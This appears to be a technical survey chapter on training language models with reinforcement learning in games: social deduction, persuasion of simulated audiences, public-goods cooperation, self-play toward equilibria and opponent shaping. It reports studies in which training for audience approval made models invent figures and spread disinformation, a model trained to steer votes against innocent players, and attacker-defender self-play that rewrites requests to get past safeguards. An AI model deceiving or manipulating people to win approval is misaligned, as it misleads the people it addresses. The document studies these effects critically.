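Greedy play is at least competent pursuit of the reward. In more complicated games, training on task reward can fail to produce even that.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games in which some players have secret loyalties. In Werewolf, the villagers discuss who might be a werewolf and vote to remove suspects, while the werewolves kill villagers at night. In Avalon, players choose teams for missions, and a hidden evil side wants those missions to fail. In Secret Hitler, players elect governments and pass policies while a hidden faction tries to take control.

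The trained model controlled one player, whose role varied from game to game. Fixed, untrained models controlled the others. The reward was 1 if the trained model's side won and 0 if it lost, so the average reward was its win rate.

- Avalon: the win rate started at about 0.23 and ended at about 0.39, with an average of only 0.25 over training.
- Werewolf: it peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38.
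- Secret Hitler: it averaged about 0.61 and ended at about 0.63.

In Secret Hitler, which Zhang and colleagues regard as the clearest success, the model's final win rate was so close to its average that it may have won about as often throughout training. The model also showed little lasting improvement in three other games.

Each point on the curves may also average only a few games. The Werewolf figures and the final Secret Hitler figure are consistent with 7, 3 and 5 wins out of 8. If each point averages only eight games, a model that wins half its games would often score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 by chance, so a single peak would mean little.

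GRPO has particular trouble with a reward like this. If each attempt at Avalon has a 23% chance of winning and attempts are grouped in eights, about one group in eight contains only losses, and the model learns nothing from it. When an attempt wins, the update also reinforces the arguments that nearly lost the game, and the win may be due to a teammate's good judgement or an opponent's mistake.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by rewarding one specific skill, identifying hidden roles. They showed the model part of a game and scored its answer against the true roles. In Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at telling good players from evil ones rose from about 0.55 to 0.78, and three other models gained 0.06 to 0.11. In Werewolf, five models' scores for naming the wolves rose by 0.09 to 0.21. Four repeat runs of the Werewolf experiment all improved, by 15 to 36 percentage points.

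The models also seem to have learned to use evidence. In Werewolf, training raised one model's score after the first day's discussion from about 0.42 to 0.53. It raised the score after the third day, when the model had much more evidence, from about 0.34 to 0.75. A model that had only learned the answer format, or which roles are common, shouldn't improve so much more on the later days. The manuscript looks unfinished, though, because Zhang and colleagues call one further Avalon curve a placeholder until a stable run completes.

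Win-only rewards did work for one role in Avalon, the Assassin. The evil side can still win after losing the missions if its Assassin correctly guesses which player is Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only as the Assassin, its win rate rose steadily, while models trained only as Merlin, a loyal servant or another evil player had noisy results. Winning is a much clearer training signal when it depends largely on one decision by the player being trained. The Assassin also learned to give short replies during the missions and save its effort for the final guess.

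In their final experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to play every member of one side. They rewarded correct guesses about roles, messages that moved other players' votes in the intended direction, and useful events such as removing an enemy. They recorded wins but did not reward them directly. The win rate rose from about 0.25 to nearly 1 in six-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 0.65 and 0.75 in Avalon.

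This is a large improvement, but the comparison with win-only training is imperfect. The trained model now controlled a whole team instead of one player, which makes coordination easier and gives each decision more influence over the result. Removing an enemy is also close to winning in Werewolf. Zhang and colleagues say that win-only rewards were unstable in preliminary whole-team runs, but the win-only curves they present come from runs where the model controlled one player.

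The weak results in these games are failures to learn rather than effects of a social dilemma, because the two sides have directly opposed interests. An agent that cooperates after training may therefore have learned to cooperate, or may not have learned how to exploit anyone.

Rewarding a more specific skill also has risks. In One Night Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues trained models to play the Minion, who wins by protecting the werewolf. The reward increased when the other players voted for an innocent player of the Minion's choice. With one DeepSeek model, the werewolf team's win rate rose by 48 percentage points. Deception is part of the game, but sellers and politicians can also gain by persuading an audience, and they may mislead real people to do it.

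### Training to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, or posts about news articles. Each prompt included the true product description, biography or article, with an instruction to stay faithful to it.

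For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then chose between the messages in the roles of 20 audience members, including fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The audience saw only the messages and could not check claims against the source, so an invented detail could win votes.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message $m_{\text{win}}$ that most of the audience preferred, given the source $a$, by minimising

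$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(m_{\text{win}} \mid a)\big]$$

The second method, text feedback, adds a term that trains the model to predict what the audience members said about both messages.

Whether this is reinforcement learning depends on how strictly one uses the term. The first update from rejection fine-tuning is a policy-gradient step in which the winning message has a reward of 1 and the losing one 0. GRPO, which El and Zou leave to future work, would also make the losing message less likely. But reinforcement learning normally continues by sampling new attempts from the updated model, whereas El and Zou made one pass over the messages they had collected. The prediction term in text feedback doesn't maximise a reward. Their experiment shows what selecting for audience approval does to a model.

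The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. The sales figures combine results from two training methods, and the election figures combine results from two models and two methods.

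The table below shows results by model and method. The win rate is the share of audience choices that went to the trained model over its original version, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns give the share of messages with the behaviour.

| Task | Model and method | Win rate | Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
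| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

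The relative increases can make small changes look dramatic. El and Zou tested on 1,024 products, so the 14% rise in misrepresentation means going from about 23 pitches to 27. They scored the messages three times. In two rounds, the misrepresentation rate was exactly the same before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the remaining round. The rise in disinformation from Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts to 49, is much better supported because it appears in all three rounds. But Llama's posts became more accurate by the same measure while becoming more popular.

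"Disinformation" has a narrow meaning here. The scorer, GPT-4o, checked whether a message introduced numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the source. An invented death toll counts, but an invented quotation or a false accusation without a number doesn't. For populism, GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "take back". For sales, it judged whether the pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive trade, which isn't quite the same as judging whether the pitch itself is false.

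El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human judgements on 20 messages per question, half positive and half negative. The two mostly agreed, except on harmful encouragement, where GPT-4o missed 4 of 10 cases. Ten negative examples are too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which would be as large as some of the rates in the table.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography, populism rose in every case, as it had with the first audience. Misrepresentation also rose, though often by less than the variation between scoring rounds. On average, election disinformation did not change and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The rise in populism was therefore the most consistent effect, although populism is also the behaviour whose harm is most open to dispute.

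The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches, one from Llama trained with text feedback and one from the original model. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulated audience. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made many of them, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

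The experiments support a narrower claim than the abstract makes. Training a model to be chosen by an audience doesn't directly penalize deception, and it sometimes makes the model less truthful, even when the prompt asks for accuracy. How often this happens depends on the model, the task and the audience. A larger penalty for dishonesty, such as customers returning products that don't match their descriptions, could change the result.

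### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. If these models are more selfish, that might suggest that reinforcement learning erodes cooperation even when the training doesn't involve strategic games. The main evidence comes from public-goods games, a social dilemma in which several players can each keep some money or pay it into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among the players.

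Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used groups of four, doubled the players' contributions and split the total equally. A player who alone contributes 1 gets back only 0.5, but if everyone contributes 1, everyone gets back 2. GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning stage, contributed in 96% of one-round games, but in 33% when prompted to reason in 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also lowered cooperation substantially.

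This is an effect of prompting, since the weights stayed the same. The prompts may also have steered the model towards selfishness. GPT-4o itself broke the problem into steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Contributing nothing is the best response in a single round, so the longer reasoning may just have helped the model find the equilibrium.

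Li and Shirado then compared pairs of models from four developers, running each game 100 times:

| Models | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public-goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The large falls in cooperation are between GPT-4o and o1 and between the two Gemini models. These pairs may differ in training data, instructions and size as well as in reasoning, so we can't tell what caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a closer comparison because extended thinking is a setting of the same model. Turning it on made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without a reasoning stage.

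When the game was repeated, selfish groups earned less. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, and the GPT-4o players gradually contributed less as well. The more o1 players a group had, the less it earned. But Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had limited reason to build a reputation.

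In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. The program multiplied contributions by 1.6. Players could join an institution whose members rewarded or punished each other. Each punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

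Models without a reasoning stage contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and there the pattern reversed:

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.28 | 43.71 | 0.22 |
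| Medium | 11.07 | 41.47 | 0.71 |
| High | 12.57 | 36.95 | 0.88 |

Groups that reasoned more contributed more but earned less, probably because they also punished more, and each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. At high reasoning effort, players earned less than the 40 tokens each would have received if nobody had contributed or punished. This group would look like the most successful of the three if judged only by its contribution rate.

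Within the same model, longer reasoning sharply lowered cooperation in GPT-4o, barely changed it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and raised contributions in o3-mini. This doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. Neither team trained a model on game payoffs, so neither tested what such training does. Their results show that without such training, a model's willingness to cooperate can depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of model, which makes it an unreliable safeguard.

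### Small models and simulated partners

The trained models in these experiments were small, mostly with 4 to 14 billion parameters. A larger model could have stronger cooperative habits, or it could find profitable lies sooner. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. The training took little computing. El and Zou's entire project took about 75 hours on a single graphics processor, and the run against GPT-5 nano took about 56.

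During training, the partners and audiences were all language models. Some were copies of the learner, while others were frozen or played a character. Unlike people, they couldn't investigate a claim outside the game, complain to a regulator or warn the next customer. Those responses might make deceiving people less profitable, but people can also be deceived in ways that a simulated audience doesn't reproduce.

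The interactions were also short. A sales pitch was a single message, and the bargaining games lasted ten rounds. A purchasing agent may deal with the same supplier for months, which leaves more time for retaliation and reputation to discourage greed, but also for two sellers' agents to settle into high prices together.

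## Can training aim at an equilibrium instead?

An agent trained on task reward may be easy for new opponents to exploit. Training towards an equilibrium would limit its losses in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent.

### Where the guarantee comes from

Suppose $p^*$ and $q^*$ are equilibrium policies for the row and column players in a zero-sum game with payoff table $A$, and the row player averages $v$ when both use them. At an equilibrium, the column player can't gain by switching to another policy $q$. The column player's gains are the row player's losses, so the row player can't lose from the switch either:

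$$p^{*\top} A q \ \ge\ p^{*\top} A q^* = v \quad \text{for every } q$$

The row player therefore averages at least $v$ even against an opponent that has studied its policy. The value $v$ can be negative, as it is for the first player in Kuhn poker. If a game has several equilibria, they all have the same value, so the row player doesn't need to know which one the opponent is playing.

A policy close to equilibrium has nearly the same guarantee. The two $p^\top A q$ terms in the formula for exploitability cancel, which leaves

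$$\text{Exploit}(A,p,q) = \max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^\top A)_j$$

The last term is the row player's worst-case average. The first term is at least $v$, because the row player can always get $v$ by responding well. The worst case is therefore at least $v$ minus the exploitability. If exploitability is 0.1, for example, it is at most 0.1 below $v$. The same reasoning applies to the column player.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this guarantee to safety training. One model plays both an attacker, which rewrites requests to get past safeguards, and a defender, which answers them. A reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1, and training rewards the defender for high scores and the attacker for low ones. If a refusal always scores 0, the defender can secure 0 against any prompt, so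 at an equilibrium no prompt can push its average score below 0. This makes the defender safe only if training reaches an equilibrium and the reward model judges harm correctly. The guarantee also covers only averages, so a defender that samples its replies could still occasionally give a harmful one. In practice, the training cut the success rate of benchmark attacks by up to 95%, but this doesn't show that the defender has reached an equilibrium.

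The guarantee fails in general-sum games because an opponent can hurt a player without helping itself. In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters are going for the stag and one switches to hare, perhaps by mistake. Its own payoff drops only from 4 to 3, but the other hunter's drops from 4 to 0. Hunting hare would have guaranteed the other hunter at least 1.

The guarantee also fails with more than two players, even if the payoffs add up to zero. We can turn any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The original players still face the same choices and risks.

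### Self-play with a baseline for each seat

Self-play is the simplest way to look for an equilibrium, and it finds one if training settles on a policy that is a best response to itself in both player roles.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. Both players used the same weights. The model received a score only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

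The two seats may not be equally good. Suppose the first player wins 70% of games between equally skilled players and loses the rest. It averages +0.4 and the second player averages −0.4. A shared baseline would be 0, since the two scores always cancel. A typical text from the first seat would then get a positive advantage, and a typical text from the second seat a negative one, regardless of quality. SPIRAL instead keeps a running average $b$ of the scores $R$ for each seat in each game:

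$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

In the example, a win is now worth about +0.6 in the first seat and +1.4 in the second. (The program updates $b$ just before subtracting it, which only shrinks every advantage by 5%.)

When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained on the raw scores, without separate baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than the word for its move, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. They are inconsistent about when the collapse happened, placing it anywhere from within 100 training steps to after 200. With separate baselines, replies stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. Since baselines like these don't change the average direction of the updates, they must have helped by reducing noise.

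Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Training against random moves failed. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the learner's win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, the model won 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. They interpret the rise against Gemini as exploitation of a static opponent and the self-play result as continued learning. But the self-play win rate doesn't show that the model was still improving, since a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its earlier self.

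*SPIRAL* mainly reports win rates and scores on reasoning tests, not exploitability. Training on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its win rate at Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 21.5% for the base model to 53.9%. The base model did worse than random play, which won 31.3%, so some of this gain may come from learning to play at all. Kuhn poker is small enough to compute how much a best response could win against the trained model, and that would have been a much more direct test of whether self-play had approached an equilibrium.

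*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also separates the seats and gives each turn its own advantage. An earlier GRPO variant with per-turn rewards normalises every reward, then adds them up from each turn onwards. MARSHAL adds up the raw rewards first, then subtracts the average of all these sums for the same seat.

To see the difference, suppose every attempt in a group is identical, so there is nothing to learn and every advantage should be zero:

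| Rewards in turns 1 and 2 | Normalise, then add | Add, then subtract the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1 | 0, +1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 0, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 |

MARSHAL's order fixes the problem when the reward comes at the end of the game, as in tic-tac-toe, but not when rewards arrive during the game, as in Hanabi, the cooperative card game that Yuan and colleagues also used.

Their tests of the two changes gave mixed results. A model trained on Kuhn poker without turn-level advantages did better in that game's first seat, with a normalised return of 92 instead of 79. But in Leduc hold'em, a larger poker game it had not trained on, its return fell from 64 to 32 in the first seat and from 62 to 31 in the second. Removing the separate treatment of seats also hurt most in Leduc.

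Yuan and colleagues found that training against a fixed expert produced narrow skills. A tic-tac-toe model trained this way did better than the self-play model at tic-tac-toe but worse at Connect Four. A Kuhn poker model trained this way scored exactly zero in every other game, which may mean it no longer produced valid moves.

They measured playing strength against tree-search programs and equilibrium players, then tested whether the skills carried over to groups of models solving problems together. In one debate system, the average score rose from 72.5% to 76.0%. Returns against an equilibrium player are a poor substitute for measuring exploitability, since in rock-paper-scissors even a player who always plays rock breaks even against an equilibrium player.

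### Why self-play can go round in circles

Self-play may never settle. In matching pennies, if the matcher (who wins when the coins match) leans towards heads, the other player shifts towards tails. The matcher then shifts towards tails too, so the other player moves back towards heads, and the cycle repeats.

Let $a$ and $b$ be how far the two players' probabilities of heads are above one half. The matcher's average payoff is $4ab$, so its gradient is $4b$, and the other player's gradient is $-4a$. If both take a step of size $\eta$ at the same time, their squared distance from the equilibrium at $a = b = 0$ becomes

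$$(a + 4\eta b)^2 + (b - 4\eta a)^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)(a^2 + b^2)$$

The players circle the equilibrium and drift away from it. With $\eta = 0.05$, the distance grows by about 2% per step until one of the probabilities reaches its limit.

*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) measured this drift. After 5,000 steps of plain gradient self-play, exploitability in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors was almost 2, the worst possible value. In such games, the average of all policies so far can approach equilibrium even while the latest policy circles it. But developers normally deploy the latest network, and averaging the weights of many networks isn't the same as averaging their policies.

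A common remedy is to pull the policy towards a reference policy, which damps the circling. The simplest choice is a fixed reference, as in magnetic mirror descent (MMD). This settles down, but at a compromise between the equilibrium and the reference. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which DeepMind used to train its Stratego program DeepNash, replaces the reference with a snapshot of the current policy every $K$ steps. GARIP uses the running average $\bar{x}$ of the policy. In a game that fits in a table, its update for one player is

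$$x_{t+1/2} = \text{softmax}\big(\log x_t + \eta(2g_t - g_{t-1})\big), \qquad x_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,x_{t+1/2} + \kappa\,\bar{x}_t$$

Here $g_t$ lists what each action earns against the opponent's current policy, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The term $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ estimates what each action will earn if the opponent's last change continues. The second step moves the policy a fraction $\kappa$ of the way back to its average. In matching pennies with $\eta = 0.05$, if the average is already at the equilibrium, pulling the players back by 3% per step outweighs the 2% drift from plain gradient steps. The pull vanishes once the policy and its average both reach the equilibrium, so it doesn't bias the result the way a pull toward a fixed reference does.

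Savcı compared exploitability at each method's default settings:

| Game | GARIP | R-NaD | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random table, 10 actions each | 0.003 | 0.094 | 0.121 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.076 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Leduc poker | 0.074 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

The comparison makes GARIP look better than it is, since Savcı found that the two methods with moving references tie once both have their best settings. GARIP is still a safer default because its moving average has a steady lag, whereas a snapshot grows more out of date until it is replaced, and at its oldest lags twice as far behind as it does on average. In a two-player coin-collecting game with neural networks, policies became exploitable in 10 of 40 runs with snapshots at $K = 200$ and in none of 40 with a moving average of about the same average lag. Over the full range of settings, both methods failed at similar rates.

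These methods help only when plain self-play cycles among strategies. In Animal Shogi, a small chess-like game, plain self-play improved steadily and produced the policy that was hardest to exploit. Pulling the policy too strongly toward its average can also make the two agree before they reach the equilibrium. Savcı proved that GARIP converges when it starts close to an equilibrium, but convergence from any starting point is still a conjecture.

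None of these experiments trained a language model. GRPO usually penalizes drift from the original model, which stays fixed, so the penalty may reduce circling while pulling play away from equilibrium. SPIRAL set this penalty to zero, so its training had no such restraint on circling.

### A growing population of best responses

Another way to avoid circling is to keep the old opponents. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, builds a population of policies by repeating four steps:

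1. Play every policy in the population against every other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Compute an equilibrium of that table, which gives a probability $\sigma$ for each policy.
3. Find a best response to an opponent who picks a policy at random according to $\sigma$.
4. Add the best response to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the population starts with a policy that always plays rock. The best response is paper, so paper is added to the population. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the new payoff table is to play only paper, and the next best response is scissors. Once the population has all three, the equilibrium is to mix them equally, no response earns more than 0 on average, and the process can stop.

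If an exact best response gains nothing, $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the whole game. A weak search in step 3 may find no gain because it missed a better response, so the result is only as reliable as the search.

Most versions of PSRO train a neural network in step 3. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead has Gemini 2.5 Pro write each policy as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules and either the opponents' code or a description of it. In the simplest variant, the model writes one program. In the second, it can revise a losing program up to ten times, and in the third, an evolutionary search called AlphaEvolve generates and tests many variations. The language model's weights never change, so this is a search for good programs rather than reinforcement learning of the model.

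People can read a policy written as code, and the program can call a random number generator, which avoids the trouble language models have with randomising.

Hennes and colleagues tested the programs in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker against a computed equilibrium strategy, a player that always calls, and a player that folds whenever possible.

| Method | Average return | Loss to the toughest opponent |
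|---|---|---|
| Code, evolutionary search | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Code, up to ten revisions | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Code, one attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with neural networks | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Computed equilibrium | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The best programs earned more than the equilibrium strategy because they learned the opponent's habits during the match. One program estimated how often its opponent would fold, then bluffed constantly against a player who always folded. Adapting this way made it a little less safe, and it lost slightly to the equilibrium player.

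The last column can understate exploitability by a lot. It covers only three opponents, and the toughest was always the equilibrium player, which doesn't adapt to exploit mistakes. An opponent designed to beat a particular program might win far more.

Hennes and colleagues used a broader test for repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 43 hand-written opponents and matches of 1,000 rounds. Programs that the model wrote without seeing any opponents won by 135 points on average but lost by 614 to their toughest opponent. With evolutionary search against the population, the average win fell to 50 points and the worst loss to 25. Showing the model the five most important opponents also helped, probably because $\sigma$ often put nearly all its weight on the latest program, and a response to that program alone could be very narrow.

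### Exploitability as the reward

Exploitability can serve as a training reward if a program can compute it. Nie and colleagues used it this way in VERGE, a method published in May 2026. The model writes two strategies for a payoff table, and its reward is 1 minus their normalised exploitability. The model therefore gets feedback on how close it came to an equilibrium without seeing the answer.

Nie and colleagues compared this with supervised fine-tuning on equilibria from an exact solver. They trained Qwen3.5-9B only on games with two or three actions per player, then tested it on larger ones. With five actions each, the success rates were:

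| Training | Best of four answers | First answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Solver's equilibria | 61% | 33% |
| Exploitability reward | 37% | 21% |

The 37% is an average of three training runs that reached 58%, 40% and 14%. A simple rule that never randomises, and always picks the action with the best worst-case outcome, succeeded in 28% of games, which is better than the weakest run.

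An answer counted as a success if its normalised exploitability was below 0.10, which is a lenient standard. In rock-paper-scissors, an answer would pass if one player's strategy was perfect and the other player chose rock 59% of the time and split the rest equally between paper and scissors, even though an opponent could win an average of about 0.39 per round against the second player.

In theory, the exploitability reward is less sensitive to small payoff changes than the solver's answers are. If every payoff changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the exploitability of a given answer changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, while the solver's equilibrium can jump to a different one. Nie and colleagues therefore tested whether VERGE outperformed supervised training on payoffs drawn from a different distribution. In one run, VERGE had a success rate of 83% in games with eight actions, compared with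 50% for supervised training. But over three runs and more games, VERGE averaged 36% and supervised training 49%.

Both methods failed almost completely when each player had twelve actions. Prompt length wasn't the main problem, since the models still solved small games padded with irrelevant text. When three of the twelve actions were useful and the other nine were obviously bad, the models solved 95% of games after supervised training and 90% after VERGE. When the nine extra actions had random payoffs, success fell to 6% and 2%. Writing out intermediate steps helped the models produce valid answers for the large games, but these answers were still exploitable. The models learned to discard bad actions and solve what was left, but they rarely solved games in which all twelve actions mattered.

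VERGE also needs the complete payoff table, which an ordinary solver can use to find the equilibrium exactly. The experiment is therefore more useful for testing whether the reward can teach equilibrium play than for solving games. A negotiation has no such table, and measuring exploitability there means finding a strong opponent.

### When both seats' rewards cancel

Each answer contains strategies for both players, so a program could score it twice, once as the row player and once as the column player, with opposite rewards. Nie and colleagues proved that GRPO would learn nothing from these rewards, so they scored each answer only once.

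Two sampled answers are enough to show why. Suppose answer $y_1$ earns 3 as the row player and −3 as the column player, and $y_2$ earns 1 and −1. The group contains the rewards 3, −3, 1 and −1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, so the advantages are +1.34 and −1.34 for $y_1$ and +0.45 and −0.45 for $y_2$. The policy gradient is proportional to

$$(1.34 - 1.34)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1) + (0.45 - 0.45)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2) = 0$$

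The rewards push each answer's probability up and down by the same amount, because for any rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ its advantages are $r_k/\sigma$ and $-r_k/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains, and it doesn't depend on the game.

Separate baselines for the two roles wouldn't solve the problem by themselves. If the row rewards 3 and 1 form one group and the column rewards −3 and −1 form another, $y_1$ gets advantages of +1 and −1, $y_2$ gets −1 and +1, and the gradient is still zero.

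Ordinary self-play avoids the problem because each player writes its own text. In SPIRAL and MARSHAL, training makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely. Using separate weights for the two players also works, since each reward then updates a different model. VERGE avoids the problem by giving each answer a single reward. GRPO can also cancel a penalty, such as the one Arumugam and colleagues put on exploitability, if every attempt in a group receives the same penalty.

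### Equilibrium training in general-sum games

Some training methods have "Nash" in their names but don't involve a game between agents in the usual sense. In Nash learning from human feedback, a judge compares rival answers to the same prompt, and the answer it prefers wins. This contest is zero-sum, so at an equilibrium the model's answers win at least half the time on average against those of any rival policy. That guarantee applies to the judge's preferences and doesn't show how the model would fare in a negotiation.

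*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) adapts one of these methods, Nash-MD-PG, to real games. Its judge compares combinations of both players' moves and prefers those in a chosen target set, such as the pure Nash equilibria, in which neither player randomises. The developer therefore has to know the target set in advance.

After training on classic two-player games, Gemma 3 12B usually played an equilibrium, which the original model rarely did. When a game had two equilibria that required the players to match each other, the trained players tended to settle on the same one. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, however, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so successful equilibrium training teaches the same behaviour that training on task reward produced.

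It is also unclear how much Nash-MD-PG contributed, because Huh and Mohapatra combined it with GRPO training, which rewarded the model for choosing the right move, answering questions about payoffs and earning good ratings from other language models.

The game of Chicken remained difficult. Two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers the other to swerve, but if neither swerves, both get the worst outcome. In each pure equilibrium, exactly one driver swerves. If two copies of a model treat their situations as identical and swerve independently with probability $s$, they make opposite choices with probability $2s(1-s)$, which is at most one half. Several rounds of conversation didn't solve the problem. The players converged only after Huh and Mohapatra trained another copy of the model to add instructions to the players' prompts.

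*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a target other than Nash equilibrium. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general for large general-sum games, and small estimation errors can change the result completely. Suppose two players earn 1 each if they both choose the first option, $\alpha$ each if they both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. A rule that picks the better-paying equilibrium switches options as $\alpha$ passes 1, so when $\alpha$ is close to 1, a tiny error in estimating it can reverse the policy.

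Their alternative, a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium, makes two changes. Players choose better actions more often but give every action some probability, so the policy shifts gradually as payoffs change. They also plan for the possibility that partners will behave worse than expected. One way to do this is to replace the average payoff $u$ with

$$-\frac{1}{\tau} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\tau u}\big]$$

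This is close to the average when $\tau$ is small and approaches the worst case as $\tau$ grows. With enough randomness and caution, there is only one such equilibrium, and it is feasible to compute.

For example, suppose two stag hunters earn 4 each, a lone stag hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter always earns 2. If the partner hunts stag 80% of the time, hunting stag earns 3.2 on average, more than the 2 from hunting hare. But with $\tau = 1$, the formula gives hunting stag a value of only 1.54, so a cautious player hunts hare.

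Gonzales and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained agents, which weren't language models, in a stag hunt on a grid. The less cautious agents learned to hunt stag together and scored about 60 points per team, while the most cautious hunted hare and scored about 20. (In their experiments, a lower $\tau$ means more caution, the reverse of the formula.) When the partner sometimes repeated a fixed action instead of acting as trained, the cautious agents kept a larger share of their original score. But even if a stag-hunting team lost half its points, it would still score higher than a hare-hunting team that lost none.

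## Can training steer agents towards a better equilibrium?

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, two players who always defect earn 10 each and two grim-trigger players earn 30 each, but exploitability is zero in both cases. Training that only lowers exploitability therefore doesn't steer players towards the better pair of strategies, and naive learners usually end up defecting.

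An agent might escape a bad equilibrium by influencing what its partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Someone outside the game can also help the players settle on a good outcome, for example by mediating, paying them or giving them a way to talk.

### Learning through the other player's update

Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) in the same paper as their tests of naive learners. Instead of treating the opponent's weights as fixed, LOLA raises the return that player 1 would get after the opponent's next update:

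$$J^1\big(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} J^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)\big)$$

Player 1's weights affect this return directly. They also affect what the opponent learns, because the opponent's gradient depends on how player 1 plays. LOLA differentiates through the opponent's update, which to a first approximation adds this term to the naive gradient:

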